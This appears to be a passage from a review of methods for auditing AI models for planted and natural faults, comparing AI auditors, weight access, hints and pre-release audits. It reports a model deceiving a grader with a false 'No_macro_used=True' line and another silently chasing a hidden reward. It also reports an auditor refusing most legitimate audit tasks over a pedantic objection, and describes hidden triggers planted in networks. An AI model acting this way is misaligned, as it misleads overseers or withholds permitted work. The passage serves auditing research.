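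The researchers planted faults through the training data. For some networks, they made sure that one rule never applied unless another did too, so the network could ignore the first rule and still pass every test drawn from the same data. Other networks learned an outdated threshold. The rest learned a hidden trigger that let through a certain type of bad request if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

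Claude Opus 5.5 then read the rules and each network's 433 weights and biases, without running any code. It correctly named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or an outdated threshold, but only one of the three with a trigger. Black-box testing was faster, taking the same model two to three minutes per network with at most 150 test requests and no access to the weights. The model tested five networks with an ignored rule or an outdated threshold this way and found the fault in all of them, but it found the fault in only one of the three with a trigger. A program that compared about 400,000 decisions with the rules separated every faulty network from the healthy ones in less than a second. This was possible because the rules give the correct decision for every input, and a chatbot's developers have no such complete set of rules.

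Opus 5.5 did less well at recognising healthy networks. Of five healthy ones, it cleared two, cleared a third only tentatively after running out of time, wrongly reported a fault in the fourth and reached no verdict on the fifth. It also missed a fault that nobody had planted in four early networks, which wrongly sent about a quarter of one type of bad request to automated planning. This is only one natural fault, but it suggests that success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones.

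Access to the weights was most useful for repairs. Opus 5.5 fixed all 16 faults it had identified, typically by changing three numbers, and 14 of the repairs didn't spoil any correct decision in the tests. Retraining also fixed the networks but changed nearly every number, and a physicist can check three changes much more easily than 433. Opus 5.5's repairs still needed testing, because some used such large weights that the network failed when it ran with less precise arithmetic.

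In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) made 24 faulty copies of eight clean models trained on data from real stroke patients. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, for example giving 27 per cent instead of 50. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or made the risk change abruptly at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could see only the model's predictions.

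GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A program written to look for these three types of fault found all 24 faults. GPT-6 Astra had similar help, because its instructions named the same three types.

The audits also produced many reports of little or no value. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, but Liu and Yang could find no basis for about 15 per cent of the 1,089. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. If one model in 20 has a serious fault, and the auditor always reports a problem in such a model, then an audit that reports a problem raises the chance of a serious fault only from 5 to less than 6 per cent.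 Developers therefore have to check each report, which they can do here because each contains a claim that a program can test on the model.

### Hints, access and skill

The clinical audits succeeded far more often than those in AuditBench, although both relied on language models. One reason is that a program can vary 25 clinical inputs systematically but can't work through every possible conversation. An investigator will find a fault that appears in most replies, such as constant flattery, by chatting with the model. If the fault appears only with certain users, the investigator has to guess which users to imitate.

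Hints make hidden faults easier to find. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of similar models, with a harmful behaviour hidden in one model of each pair, and another team tried to identify the compromised model. With hints, methods based on adversarial attacks identified the compromised image classifier every time. For language models, every effective method needed a hint about the kind of input that triggers the behaviour. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study needed the same kind of help with image classifiers.

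The ability to run calculations mattered more than access to weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patients and planted an unusual relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, either on the weights or only on the network's predictions, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, in networks of up to 38,401 weights, and did equally well with both types of access. When it had the weights but couldn't run calculations, it did well on networks with 353 weights and became unreliable at 3,457.

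These networks had at most 20 inputs, so predictions alone could reveal almost everything about them. The result may not apply to language models, whose inputs are too varied to test so thoroughly. For language models, access to the training data can matter more than access to the weights, since it led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' investigator directly to the invented documents. But the investigator did worse when it could also search data from later stages of training, because it expected to find the cause there and spent most of its effort on that data.

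The investigator's instructions can matter as much as its tools. In the same experiments by Liu and Yang, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when its system instruction was only "Answer the user's request." It objected, for example, that a group's risk can't be judged too low without a reference to compare it with, which was mathematically correct but unhelpful. After the researchers added an instruction to choose a reasonable reference and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks. Similarly, in AuditBench, assisted text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but the investigator succeeded on these in only about 15 per cent of runs when it had to write the prompts itself. Developers should therefore try better ways of using a tool before giving it up as unhelpful.

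### Audits before release

Anthropic used tests and inspection for different purposes in the audits it ran before releasing models in 2026. For example, automated behavioural tests first showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's result, and inspection then suggested why.

Developers can also inspect activations before testing inputs and outputs. While auditing Claude Mythos Preview, the company examined a training task that told the model not to use macros. The model used one anyway and wrote "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a program that would grade the task and an intent to mislead that program with the line. Someone reading only the script could have seen that the model broke the rule and made a false statement, but not that the statement was meant for a grader.

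Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar idea on Opus 4.6. They asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then steered it as in the rabbit experiment, using a description edited to say that even numbers brought a penalty. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered in a random direction, which is good evidence that the reward had influenced its choice.

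Such cases show that an audit can find faults, but they don't show how many it misses. The evaluation group METR raised this problem in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

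Tests with planted faults can help developers judge how much a clean audit should reassure them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would find such a behaviour 87 per cent of the time, as the best tool did with the easiest AuditBench models, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. If it would find the behaviour only 22 per cent of the time, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models best resemble the frontier models developers will have to audit.
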